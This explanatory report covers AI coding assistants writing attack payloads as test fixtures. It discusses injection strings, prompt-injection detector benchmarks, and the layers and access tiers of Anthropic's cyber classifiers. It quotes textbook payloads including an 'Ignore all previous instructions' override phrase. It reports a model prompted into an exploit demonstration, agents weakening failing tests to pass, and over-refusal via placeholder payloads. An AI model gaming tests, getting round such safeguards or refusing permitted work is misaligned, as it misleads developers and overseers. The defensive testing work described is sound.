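# Requests to AI coding assistants for attack payloads as test fixtures

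## What are attack payloads doing in a test suite?

An attack payload is the part of a malicious input that does the harm or carries the hostile instruction. To check that a program stops hostile input, developers have to feed it some, so they store payloads beside their code and run the program on them whenever the code changes. A payload stored this way is a test fixture, which is fixed data kept with a program's tests and used to check its behavior. Many developers now write code with AI assistants, and some ask the assistants to write these fixtures too. This creates a problem because an attacker could use the same text.

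Suppose a developer's website has a comment form, and she has written a filter that strips each comment of anything a visitor's browser might run as code and passes the rest to the page. She asks an assistant for tests that prove the filter works. Her filter is a sanitizer, meaning code that removes or neutralizes the dangerous parts of an input before anything uses it. A detector would only label each comment as malicious or harmless and leave other code to decide what to do with it. To test either one, the assistant has to write comments that contain hostile code, because comments like "Lovely photos, thank you" can't show whether the code handles an attack.

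### Input that turns into a command

Most of these payloads are for injection attacks, in which a program treats input as a command when it should treat it as data. The oldest well-known kind targets databases. MITRE, the non-profit behind a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the flaw as input being "interpreted as SQL instead of ordinary user data". SQL is the language programs use to query databases.

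IEEE's *SQL Injection* explains the textbook string, `' OR '1'='1`, with a login form. The site builds its query by joining `SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '`, whatever the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark. The textbook string closes the quotation early, so the database treats the rest as a second condition, that 1 equals 1. This is true for every row in the table, so the query returns all the users and the visitor gets past the login. Injection into a web page works on the same principle, with a browser in place of the database. The attacker's comment contains a script, which runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page.

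Prompt injection is the newer kind. It targets a language model, and its payload is an instruction hidden in text that the model reads. The standard example opens with "Ignore all previous instructions", which the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's public guidance follows with a demand that the model reveal its hidden rules. An attacker can type this into a chat window or plant it in a web page that someone later asks a model to summarize. The Centre explains that a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data unless the application's design enforces the difference. Databases have a fairly clean remedy, the parameterized query, which sends the command and the data separately. A language model takes in both as one stream of text, so developers rely more on detectors and need payloads to test them.

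### What harmless tests miss

If the comment filter has a bug that makes it return every comment unchanged, a test suite of only friendly comments will still pass, because the filter is supposed to leave those alone. The results would be the same with a perfect filter or no filter.

Benchmarks of AI-written code show how often working code is insecure. In these benchmarks, a model writes a small web application, ordinary tests check that it works, and stored attacks then check whether it is safe. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) introduces 40 such tasks and tests a range of models on them. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, produced working code about 83% of the time, and code that both worked and withstood the attacks 36% of the time. More than half of its programs that passed the ordinary tests were therefore open to attack.

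That model dates from 2025, and newer results on a related benchmark look better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three runs in which the prompt included no reminder about security. In the first, 17 of 26 working applications resisted the attacks, followed by 16 of 23 in the second and 18 of 24 in the third. Overall, about three in ten working applications still failed. The numbers are small and the tasks differ from those of von Arx and colleagues, so the difference between the two sets of results does not measure progress.

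A developer who relies on the assistant to mention a weakness may not hear about it. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested agents on real C and C++ projects. They removed a piece of security-critical code, had an AI agent rewrite it, and then ran the program on a stored input known to crash the flawed version. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, three of the agents identified the specific flaw about 70% of the time. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 raised the problem in its closing message in 11.8% of vulnerable cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The crashing input exposed the flaw in every vulnerable case, but only because the researchers counted code as vulnerable when that input crashed it.

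That last point limits what any fixture can establish. Sun and colleagues write that a failed attack test guarantees that a vulnerability exists, while a passed one shows only that these particular inputs did not get through. So the tests can't give the developer proof that her comment form is safe, only evidence that it blocks the attacks in her test suite.

Standard guidance on software testing recommends tests that can involve attack payloads. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), which the US standards agency NIST published after a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, includes negative tests, which try invalid inputs and check what the software should not do. It also recommends keeping tests designed to catch earlier bugs, usually called regression tests. If an attack once got through, the input that did it stays in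 the suite so that nobody reintroduces the hole by accident, and a mature project can build up a small collection of these inputs. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) also asks people who report a vulnerability to supply test cases.

### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector can fail in two directions, and measuring both takes two kinds of fixture. Say a team runs its detector on 1,000 stored inputs, 100 malicious and 900 harmless, with this result:

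| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector caught, 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flagged, 18 of 900, or 2%. A person reading the alerts would also want to know the precision, which is the share of alerts that were real attacks, 90 of 108, or about 83%.

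Without malicious inputs, the team can calculate the false-alarm rate but not the detection rate or precision, and a detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score. If the suite has only malicious inputs, the team can measure only the detection rate, and a detector that flags everything would catch 100% of attacks. Overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. The detector in the table got 972 of 1,000 inputs right (97.2%), but a useless detector that lets everything through would still get 900 right (90%).

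Precision also depends on the share of inputs that are attacks. That share is one in ten in the table, but it may be one in a thousand on a live website. If the same detector, with its 90% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate, checked 100,000 comments of which 100 were attacks, it would catch 90 of them and raise 1,998 false alarms, so its precision would drop to about 4%. A team that uses the 83% from its test suite to predict precision on the live site will greatly overestimate it. The detection and false-alarm rates do carry over, as long as the stored inputs resemble the real ones.

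The harmless inputs are also hard to choose, because the informative ones are benign look-alikes, which resemble attacks. If all 900 are bland, the 2% figure makes the detector look better than it is. The surname O'Brien contains the same quotation mark that opens the textbook SQL injection attack. A customer may write "please ignore my previous message" and mean it literally. An article about prompt injection will probably quote a well-known injection prompt in full. A detector that blocks all of these is matching punctuation and phrases, and only look-alikes in the test suite will reveal this.

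Attack fixtures themselves need the same two-sided check, because one that reports a vulnerability in every program is as useless as one that never reports any. Von Arx and colleagues therefore accepted an automatically written attack only if it succeeded against a vulnerable version of a program and failed against a repaired version of it.

### Assistants that write payloads unasked

AI coding assistants have moved from returning snippets of code in a chat window to working directly in a project's repository, its store of code. These coding agents are language models connected to tools. They open files, write changes, check whether the tests pass and try again. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit devoted to software security, describes the agents of 2026 as programs that edit files, run commands, install packages, run tests and submit the result, often with nobody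 approving each step. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, of more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed between May and July 2026, 90% used such agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily.

As a result, the developer with the comment form can request a payload without mentioning attacks. If she writes "add tests for this function," the agent will open the file, find the line that strips out scripts, and need a comment containing a script, since only that input shows whether the line works. Ordinary test coverage targets also create a need for payloads. Black and colleagues recommend that a test suite execute at least 80% of a program's statements, and the statements that handle hostile input mostly run only when they receive it.

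Sometimes the request is a standing instruction. Many agents read a file of general instructions before each task, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) published a guide with sample text for such files. One of the sample's many instructions is to write unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions) for security-critical code, "including negative tests to ensure the code fails safely". A team that pastes this in has asked for hostile inputs in every relevant task from then on, quite possibly without realizing it. Aniszczyk and colleagues were still recommending the guide in May 2026.

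OWASP is warier of letting the agent do this work. Agents sometimes get a suite to pass by deleting or weakening a failing test, and tests from the same agent that wrote the code offer no independent check. OWASP advises adding adversarial cases that the AI did not generate, including malformed payloads, and writing the tests for input validation by hand. The concern is reasonable but applies mostly to agents that test their own code. The developer with the comment form wrote the filter herself, so an assistant that supplies the attacks provides an independent check, provided she reads what it wrote.

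It is hard to say exactly how often agents already do this. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 code changes that agents had proposed to public projects between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, and confirmed 1,293 of them, a little under 4%, as security work. They classified 755 of those as involving testing and 434 as involving input validation, with some in both categories. In one, the agent added a sanitizer that removes line breaks from text bound for a message header, where a stray line break can insert an extra header, and wrote unit tests for it. The study did not count how many of the 755 contained attack inputs, so 755 is at best an upper limit for that sample. The sample also predates most of the adoption that JetBrains measured.

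### Two ways to get it wrong

Payloads are dual use, meaning they are useful to both defenders and attackers. Von Arx and colleagues, whose tool has a language model write working attacks as test material, acknowledge that somebody could use its output for more targeted attacks. They judge the risk small because the tool is designed to tell vulnerable code from safe code and does nothing to make attacks stronger.

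An assistant asked for payloads can make two mistakes. Over-refusal is declining a request it should have helped with. Leakage is giving harmful help it should have withheld, in this setting often to somebody who claims a defensive purpose. Both are possible because a payload's text doesn't show who owns the target system or whether they agreed to the test. The string `' OR '1'='1` is the same in a fixture file as in a stranger's login form. The assistant has only the wording of the request and perhaps a repository to judge by, and an attacker can make both look plausible.

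The harm from providing or refusing a payload varies greatly with the payload. Providing a textbook string does almost no harm, since public payload collections already contain it, while refusing one can leave a filter untested. With a working attack on a particular company's unrepaired product, providing it may well do more harm than refusing. Over-refusal can also be hard to notice. An assistant might produce the whole test file but put a phrase such as "malicious input here" where the payload belongs. The comment filter would return that phrase unchanged and the test could easily pass, leaving the developer unaware that the filter had never been tested against an attack.

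The assistant is in effect a detector that screens requests instead of comments. So is any safety classifier, a separate system that screens the requests or the answers. Over-refusal is a false alarm, and leakage is a missed attack. An assistant can avoid all leakage by refusing everything, or all over-refusal by helping everybody, so a refusal rate published without a leakage rate is incomplete in the same way as results from a detector tested only on friendly comments.

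## What makes a good set of test payloads, and where do teams get them?

A useful set of test payloads covers every known class of attack that the code should stop, with several variations of each. It also includes harmless inputs that resemble attacks and, when the code is a trained detector, items that were not in its training data. Leaving out any of these distorts the results in a different way, as studies of prompt injection detectors show.

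### Coverage and variation

A test set shows how a detector performs only on the classes of attack it contains. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen prompt injection detectors on three public benchmarks. Each detector scores inputs and flags those above a threshold, which Liu set so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless inputs. In one benchmark, AgentDojo, every attack tries to make a simulated AI agent do something consequential, such as sending money. Another, BIPIA, also includes attacks that merely divert the model to an unrelated task. PIGuard, a detector trained on BIPIA material, caught 93% of these diversions. The next best caught 39%, and the rest 20% or less. A team that tested only on AgentDojo would miss this gap.

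Test payloads need to vary because a detector can learn to recognize one wording instead of the attack behind it. A large set can still lack variety. Liu's 1,152 attack examples from AgentDojo all come from eight templates. The text around the payload has to vary as well. Prismor, another of the fifteen detectors, caught 72% of the AgentDojo attacks but only 15% of attacks from a different collection, which Liu put into product names in a simulated online shop. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) saw a similar drop in a detector they trained. It caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial vocabulary, but only 44% of those phrased in programming vocabulary.

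### Look-alikes and false alarms

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a widely used set of look-alikes called NotInject to expose detectors that merely react to suspicious words. They ranked words by frequency, once in a collection of prompt injections and once in a collection of ordinary prompts, and calculated for each word *w*

Δr(*w*) = R_b(*w*) − R_m(*w*)

where R_b is the word's rank in the harmless text and R_m its rank in the attacks. If "ignore" were the 3,000th most common word in ordinary prompts and the 50th in attacks, the difference would be 2,950, a sign that the word is typical of attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise then weeded out irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining trigger words, 113 sentences for each number, and the researchers checked all 339 by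 hand. A question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning in one's code is the kind of text that causes trouble.

Li and Liu tried several detectors on these sentences and on attacks from two other benchmarks, with these results:

| Detector | False alarms on NotInject | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
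| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to act as a detector | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard caught nearly every attack but also flagged nearly every NotInject sentence and 73% of ordinary harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 raised almost no false alarms but missed most attacks.

Adding attack examples to a detector's training data can make false alarms worse, as Li and Liu found when developing their own detector, InjecGuard. After they added 435 model-written attacks, it caught 76% of attacks, up from 70%, but its false alarm rate on NotInject rose from 25% to 36%. They then tested every word fragment in the detector's vocabulary, one at a time, to find those it flagged. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts around these fragments, and retraining the detector on them lowered its false alarm rate to 13%.

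Newer detectors do much better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a new detector called LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms on it. Granite raised the most of the models compared, flagging 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three.

However, a good score on NotInject may only mean that a detector has trained on similar sentences. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained a detector on two collections of attacks, and it flagged 65.2% of NotInject. When they included NotInject sentences in the training data, the figure fell to 0.6%.

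Shire and Kim found that this kind of improvement may not carry over to text from other sources. They gathered 872 harmless prompts about security, AI and related subjects from public collections, and wrote another 600 look-alikes themselves. Their best detector had an F1 score (which combines detection rate and precision) above 0.98 out of 1 on ordinary test data, but it flagged 31% of the gathered prompts and 48% of the purpose-written ones. After they added 419 purpose-written look-alikes to its training data, it flagged only 0.1% of the purpose-written test prompts, but still 31% of the gathered ones. They chose both groups to be difficult, so these rates don't predict how often the detector would raise a false alarm in normal use. The comparison suggests that look-alikes from one author have a lot in common, and that a detector can learn to pass them without learning much about other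 people's writing.

Some harmless inputs set off detectors even though they wouldn't look like attacks to a person. In Liu's tests, PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message saying that a password had been updated. PIGuard and InjecGuard scored everything Liu tried identically, so PIGuard is in effect the detector that Li and Liu had designed to avoid false alarms. It flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, the data that an agent gets back from email, banking and other services. One flagged output is enough to stop a task, so PIGuard would have blocked about 60% of the tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails but 67% of harmless outputs in a simulated customer-service system. Technical documentation also commonly triggers false alarms. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a 5.7% false-alarm rate on harmless retrieved text, mostly where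 it contained language resembling instructions.

The harmless half of a test set should therefore come, as far as possible, from data the program will receive. For the developer with the comment form, this is real comments, including awkward ones such as "I <3 this recipe", which contains the same angle bracket that opens a script tag.

### Keeping test items out of training

PIGuard caught 95% of the BIPIA attacks, more than any other detector, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. Its public training data includes 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, which explains the difference. Liu tested it only on BIPIA attacks absent from that data, but these came from the same source as the ones it was trained on and were placed in the same kinds of emails and tables. A team that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would have greatly overestimated its performance in an agent like AgentDojo's.

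Removing exact duplicates is therefore not enough. Shire and Kim group each original text with all its paraphrases and disguised versions before splitting the data, so that a detector isn't trained on one version and tested on another. Splitting by time is stricter. Hashmi and colleagues used data from LLMail-Inject, a two-phase competition in which people tried to trick an email assistant, to train a model to predict which messages would cause the assistant to use a tool. The model's F1 was 0.53 when they split the data randomly, but fell to 0.08 when they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second.

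Handwritten code can have a milder version of the same problem. If a developer writes her filter while looking at ten payloads, it may stop those ten and little else, so she should hold some back until the filter is finished. Even a well-separated set is fixed, so it overstates security against attackers who adapt, which is why Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds.

### What teams can download

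Some test payloads are harmless. Antivirus researchers agreed on a 68-character file that their products report as a virus, although it contains no viral code and only prints a short message when run. *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, from the European antivirus research institute EICAR, explains that many users wanted to check that their antivirus software worked, and compares using a real virus for this to "setting fire to the dustbin in your office" to test a smoke detector. EICAR also offers the file inside a zip archive, and inside a zip within a zip, so that users can check whether a scanner looks into archives. For spam filters, Apache SpamAssassin's *The GTUBE* provides an equivalent 68-byte string and asks the filters' makers to add a rule that detects it.

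These strings test whether the parts of a system are connected. AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018), from a standards body for antivirus testing, describes the EICAR file as a way to check that security software is installed and active. The file can't measure a detection rate, since a scanner that recognized only this file would pass. If the developer's site accepted file uploads and sent them to a scanner, the EICAR file would show whether the site rejects what the scanner flags. It wouldn't help test her comment filter, which should leave the string alone because it contains no script.

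For a filter like hers, public collections of attack strings are the obvious place to start. The OWASP Core Rule Set, a free set of rules for firewalls that screen web requests, comes with regression tests that pair sample requests with the rules they should or should not trigger. For prompt injection, there are research collections such as BIPIA and InjecAgent, which contains 62 attack instructions. Public collections cover known classes of attack well, but anyone building a detector can also train on them. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks. This gave it no advantage in Liu's simulated shop, where it caught 52% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 56% of those containing other attacks. The attacks were short prompts in the training data but were buried in product data in the shop.

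Attacks captured from real systems are more realistic but harder to obtain. EICAR describes antivirus researchers exchanging encrypted virus samples with colleagues they know and trust, and advises them to politely decline requests from strangers. Public datasets contain few captured prompt injections. Of the 18,363 injections in Shire and Kim's main collection, 802 come from datasets that originated in real deployments. Captured data also omits attacks that nobody noticed.

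Competitions yield many more payloads. LLMail-Inject has more than 460,000 submissions from people who adjusted their attacks to get past an email assistant's defenses, and it records how far each attempt got. Fewer than 1% succeeded completely, so a random sample consists almost entirely of attacks that failed at some stage. The dataset also has very little harmless email, and every entrant attacked the same kind of assistant. A detector that Hashmi and colleagues trained on this data alone scored an F1 of only 0.45 on BIPIA.

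### Model-written payloads and tests

Language models already write a good deal of the attack data that researchers use. Li and Liu had GPT-4o-mini write injections in 17 formats, including emails, tables and log files, because some of these were rare in the public datasets. Shire and Kim used the same model to rephrase attacks from classes with few examples. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) used generated data most extensively. Their *AgentDrift* has 12,536 synthetic records of agents performing tasks, all generated by one openly available model, and the injection succeeds in 5,536 of them.

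The usual weakness of a payload set is repetition. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found recurring templates and a narrow range of attack goals in their data, and they advise against using it to train a model to classify those goals. They also checked the records with a language model, but it misjudged the harmless look-alikes, so they audited 1,200 records by hand.

Imperfect payloads can still be useful. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Security Attack Detectors Generated by LLMs*, Pasini, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked models to write many versions of a detector for web injection attacks and, separately, inputs for testing them. They ran the detectors on these inputs and kept the ones that did best. Selecting detectors this way improved results on real test data by an average of 37 percentage points for script injection and 6 for SQL injection, on a measure similar to F1 that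 gives more weight to catching attacks. Asking GPT-4 to rate the detectors directly didn't help, because it put more than 95% of them in the top two grades and its ratings had almost no relation to how well the detectors worked.

A payload also needs a test around it that calls the right code and checks the right result. *How Can ChatGPT Support Human Security Testers* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this, looked at 49 applications that used libraries with known vulnerabilities. To get tests that would show whether each application had inherited the flaw, the researchers gave GPT-4 the application's code, details of the vulnerability and a public test that demonstrated it in the library itself. GPT-4 produced a working demonstration for 24 applications, while two older automatic tools managed 4 and 0. Without the public test to imitate, it produced none. Its success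 rate was 75% when the application passed data straight to the vulnerable function and 11% when the connection was indirect. A later version of the study tried five other models, each of which succeeded in at least 17 cases.

Tests from models of that generation often checked too little. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which five models, including GPT-4, wrote tests that ran the code but often missed faults the researchers had planted in it. For the comment filter, such a test might feed in a script and check only that the filter returned some text. A test can also be too strict. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) warns that a security test may reject a safe program that works differently from what the test expects. For example, one safe filter might delete a script, and another might convert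 it into text that the browser displays without running. A test that requires an empty result would wrongly fail the second filter. Running each test against both a vulnerable and a repaired program, as von Arx and colleagues did, exposes many mistakes of both kinds.

More recent evidence is encouraging, though less specific to security. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), model-written tests caught 69% of 29 real bugs in Python programs, compared with 17% for existing human-written tests. The comparison probably overstates the model's advantage, because the model had relevant material from the project and the human tests were general-purpose. Practitioners have also found models useful for fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied inputs to make it fail. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) summarizes an industry meeting where participants said that model-suggested inputs had increased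 their fuzzing coverage two or three times, but this is their own account, not a controlled measurement.

### What an assistant adds

Getting a textbook payload from an assistant saves little more than a search, whoever is asking. A refusal delays the developer by a few minutes, or longer if she doesn't know where to look.

The assistant contributes more when it adapts known payloads to a particular program. It can put a public payload into the format the program reads, call the right function and check for the right result. Liu's results suggest that the format matters, since detectors that did well on one form of input often did badly on another. An assistant can also write look-alikes and the checks that decide whether a test passes, both of which improve the test suite and are of little use to an attacker.

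Fitting an attack to a program is riskier when the program belongs to someone else. Some of the tests in Zhang and colleagues' study exposed previously unreported vulnerabilities, four of which received entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. This is a good outcome when testers report what they find, but an attacker could have used the same tests to look for ways to break in. GPT-4 needed a public example to produce those tests. Current models are much more capable and may need less help, which would make them more useful to defenders but also more likely to help an attacker.

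The developer's request is at the easy end of this range. She needs some well-known scripts, harmless comments that resemble them, and tests that call her own filter. Only the scripts could help an attacker, and anyone can download them.

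## What do the published rules allow, and how are they enforced?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed rules about which security work its assistants should help with. The rules don't mention test payloads or fixtures, so a developer has to infer from the listed activities whether her request is allowed. Tests for her own code seem to be fine. A few kinds of fixture match items that Anthropic blocks even when the purpose is defensive, but someone building a malware scanner is much more likely to need those than the developer with the comment form.

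### Four categories of security work

In a mid-2026 post about its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic described four categories of security work that it trains its safety classifiers to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, malicious documents, getting past antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, bypassing a login | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
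| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, setting up firewalls | Allow, apart from mistaken blocks |

Security professionals routinely work with exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) and run penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a system). Anthropic distinguishes legitimate cases from harmful ones by who is doing the work and under what authorization. The prohibited activities help attackers far more than defenders.

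The developer's tests look benign because Anthropic lists as benign both secure coding and the discussion of security practices found in textbooks or on Wikipedia, and those sources cover the usual scripts and SQL strings. Sample requests for testing a firewall would probably be benign as part of setting up firewalls. A regression test for a repaired vulnerability is harder to classify. Fixing a known vulnerability is benign, but a test that fully demonstrates one is close to a small exploit, and Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits because attackers can sometimes build them from public vulnerability reports. The tests in Zhang and colleagues' study, which triggered known library flaws inside other applications, could be classified either way.

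Fixtures for products that look for malware are harder to get. To test a mail scanner thoroughly, a team might want a document containing a hostile macro (a small program inside the document), but Anthropic prohibits help with malicious documents and macros. Another team might want to check whether its antivirus product still recognizes a malware sample after it has been disguised. Disguising malware counts as defense evasion, which is also prohibited. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, but prohibits them because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks. The prohibition therefore depends on what the assistant would produce, regardless of why the team wants it. A team that only needs to know that its scanner is connected can use the EICAR file instead.

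None of the four lists mentions prompt injection, so a developer building a detector for it has less guidance than the developer with the comment form. The closest guidance is a remark that techniques for making Claude reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions it works under, are not a cybersecurity risk. Anthropic publishes those prompts itself. The remark suggests that Anthropic's cyber classifiers should not flag the textbook payload, which ends with a demand for the model's hidden rules. A more realistic payload, such as an instruction for an email agent to forward someone's files to a stranger, resembles data theft, which is on the prohibited list.

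The same Anthropic post contains a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. A jailbreak scores zero if it gives attackers nothing beyond what they already have. In one example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a famous vulnerability in a logging library, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The same principle would favor allowing textbook payloads, since a string from a public collection gives an attacker nothing new. However, the scale measures how badly safeguards have failed, and Anthropic doesn't propose it as a test for individual requests.

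The company's own descriptions are also not entirely consistent. Its post lists reverse engineering of malware as benign, while Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its guide to getting fewer blocks, lists malware analysis as work that users may need approval for. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) goes further, saying the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". The four categories are best read as describing what the classifiers should do, and users may find the classifiers stricter in practice.

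### From request to block

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers of defense, none of them perfect. The first is the model itself, which Anthropic trains to decline dangerous requests. Only this layer can ask the user a question or write part of what she wants. But it can also be too ready to accept claims of authorization that it can't verify, such as "This is for my test suite." Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5.

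The second layer runs outside the model's control and has two stages. First, a probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity instead of its words, screens all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system then combines the outputs of the probe and the classifier to decide whether to block the conversation. A request for attack payloads is plainly about security, so it would likely set off the probe, and the outcome would usually depend on the second stage.

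Anthropic trained this classifier on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that automated testers generated. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks in which a model works as an agent, because those make large-scale abuse possible. Coding agents that write tests also work through long tasks, so a fixture that the classifier evaluates is often one step among many.

When the classifier blocks a request to Fable, the user usually still gets an answer. On most interfaces, the system notifies her and passes the request to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is older and less capable. Pogorelec (2026) confirms in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, the current version, still uses Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests. In the last layer of enforcement, Anthropic analyzes past traffic for patterns of misuse.

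A developer who asks for a textbook payload loses very little from a fallback to Opus 4.8, which can write one just as well. She loses more if the request is part of a difficult programming task, for which she had good reason to choose the stronger model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) cites a footnote in Anthropic's results showing that the cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by about five points on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, even though the tasks involved no cybersecurity. paddo also reports that in Anthropic's attack evaluations, every successful attack happened while the fallback model was running.

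Opus 4.8 may also decline. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a July 2026 help page, describes similar classifiers that block prohibited and high-risk requests on the company's less powerful models. The developer with the comment form should get her tests from either model, but both could block the team's request for a hostile macro.

### The safety margin

A classifier can't perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so Anthropic sets it to block some that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. Each has a small chance of being harmful, and blocking them all makes it less likely that a dangerous one gets through.

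Suppose a simplified classifier scores 100 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones from 0 to 100 by how dangerous they look. If it blocks everything above 80, it might stop 90 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones. If it blocks everything above 50, it might stop 98 harmful requests and 600 harmless ones. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical. Lowering the threshold stops 8 more harmful requests and 550 more harmless ones, because harmless requests are far more common and some look suspicious.

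Requests for test fixtures are especially likely to be in that band because they are benign but resemble harmful requests, and the attack text in them is real. Anthropic writes that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to avoid the classifier, and a file of working injection strings doesn't look clearly safe unless the classifier weighs the surrounding code heavily.

For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch. The model shares its underlying abilities with Mythos 5, which can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic expected the false alarms to frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

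The rules became stricter still within weeks. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, and it described the work as routine defense. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and acknowledged that this would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The classifier makes fixture work harder, since security tests often need small demonstrations like this one. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

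Anthropic has since loosened the rules. With Fable 5.1, released on September 1, it began letting all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Previously, it aimed to block searches for flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. It still blocks searches in compiled binaries, the form of a program that a computer runs, because attackers often have only the binary while defenders usually have the source. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the model is more capable, but it retrained the classifiers to interfere less with secure coding and fixing known flaws. They still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

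The change helps a developer who wants her agent to find a weakness in her filter and then write a test for it, because finding the weakness is now explicitly allowed. Writing the test is still allowed only if the classifier labels it a test rather than an exploit.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% in early testing compared with Fable 5.1, while the model continued to block penetration testing and exploit generation. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) had already announced about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Both figures suggest that many of the earlier blocks weren't necessary for safety. The 60% figure covers all cybersecurity blocks, so it doesn't measure how the blocking of test payload requests changed.

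### Verified access

Anthropic's answer to the people it blocks is to find out who they are. As Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, organizations can apply for Mythos if their work needs looser safeguards. They do this through the Cyber Verification Program, which since October 2026 has had three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
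| Work covered | Detection engineering, malware analysis, incident response, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, imitating attackers, exploit development | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
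| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

A team that needs payloads for a detector is doing detection engineering, which means building and testing the rules and models that spot attacks. It therefore belongs in Defense Access, the easiest tier to enter. Anthropic says developers don't need the program for everyday secure coding, which should include work on the comment filter. But it recommends Defense Access for developers who do security-related work, if their organization has it.

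Some fixtures might need a higher tier. Defense Access covers validating vulnerabilities, which usually means triggering them, but exploit development requires Red Team Access. Anthropic hasn't published where validation ends and exploit development begins. Every tier still prohibits a few activities, including mass destruction of data, denial of service and extortion. That list is much shorter than the prohibited category in the post on Fable 5, and it leaves out malware development and evasion. In July, Anthropic told approved users that all prohibited activities would stay blocked, but Red Team Access now includes offensive tools. An approved team may therefore be able to get some of the fixtures that Fable refuses, although Anthropic hasn't confirmed this.

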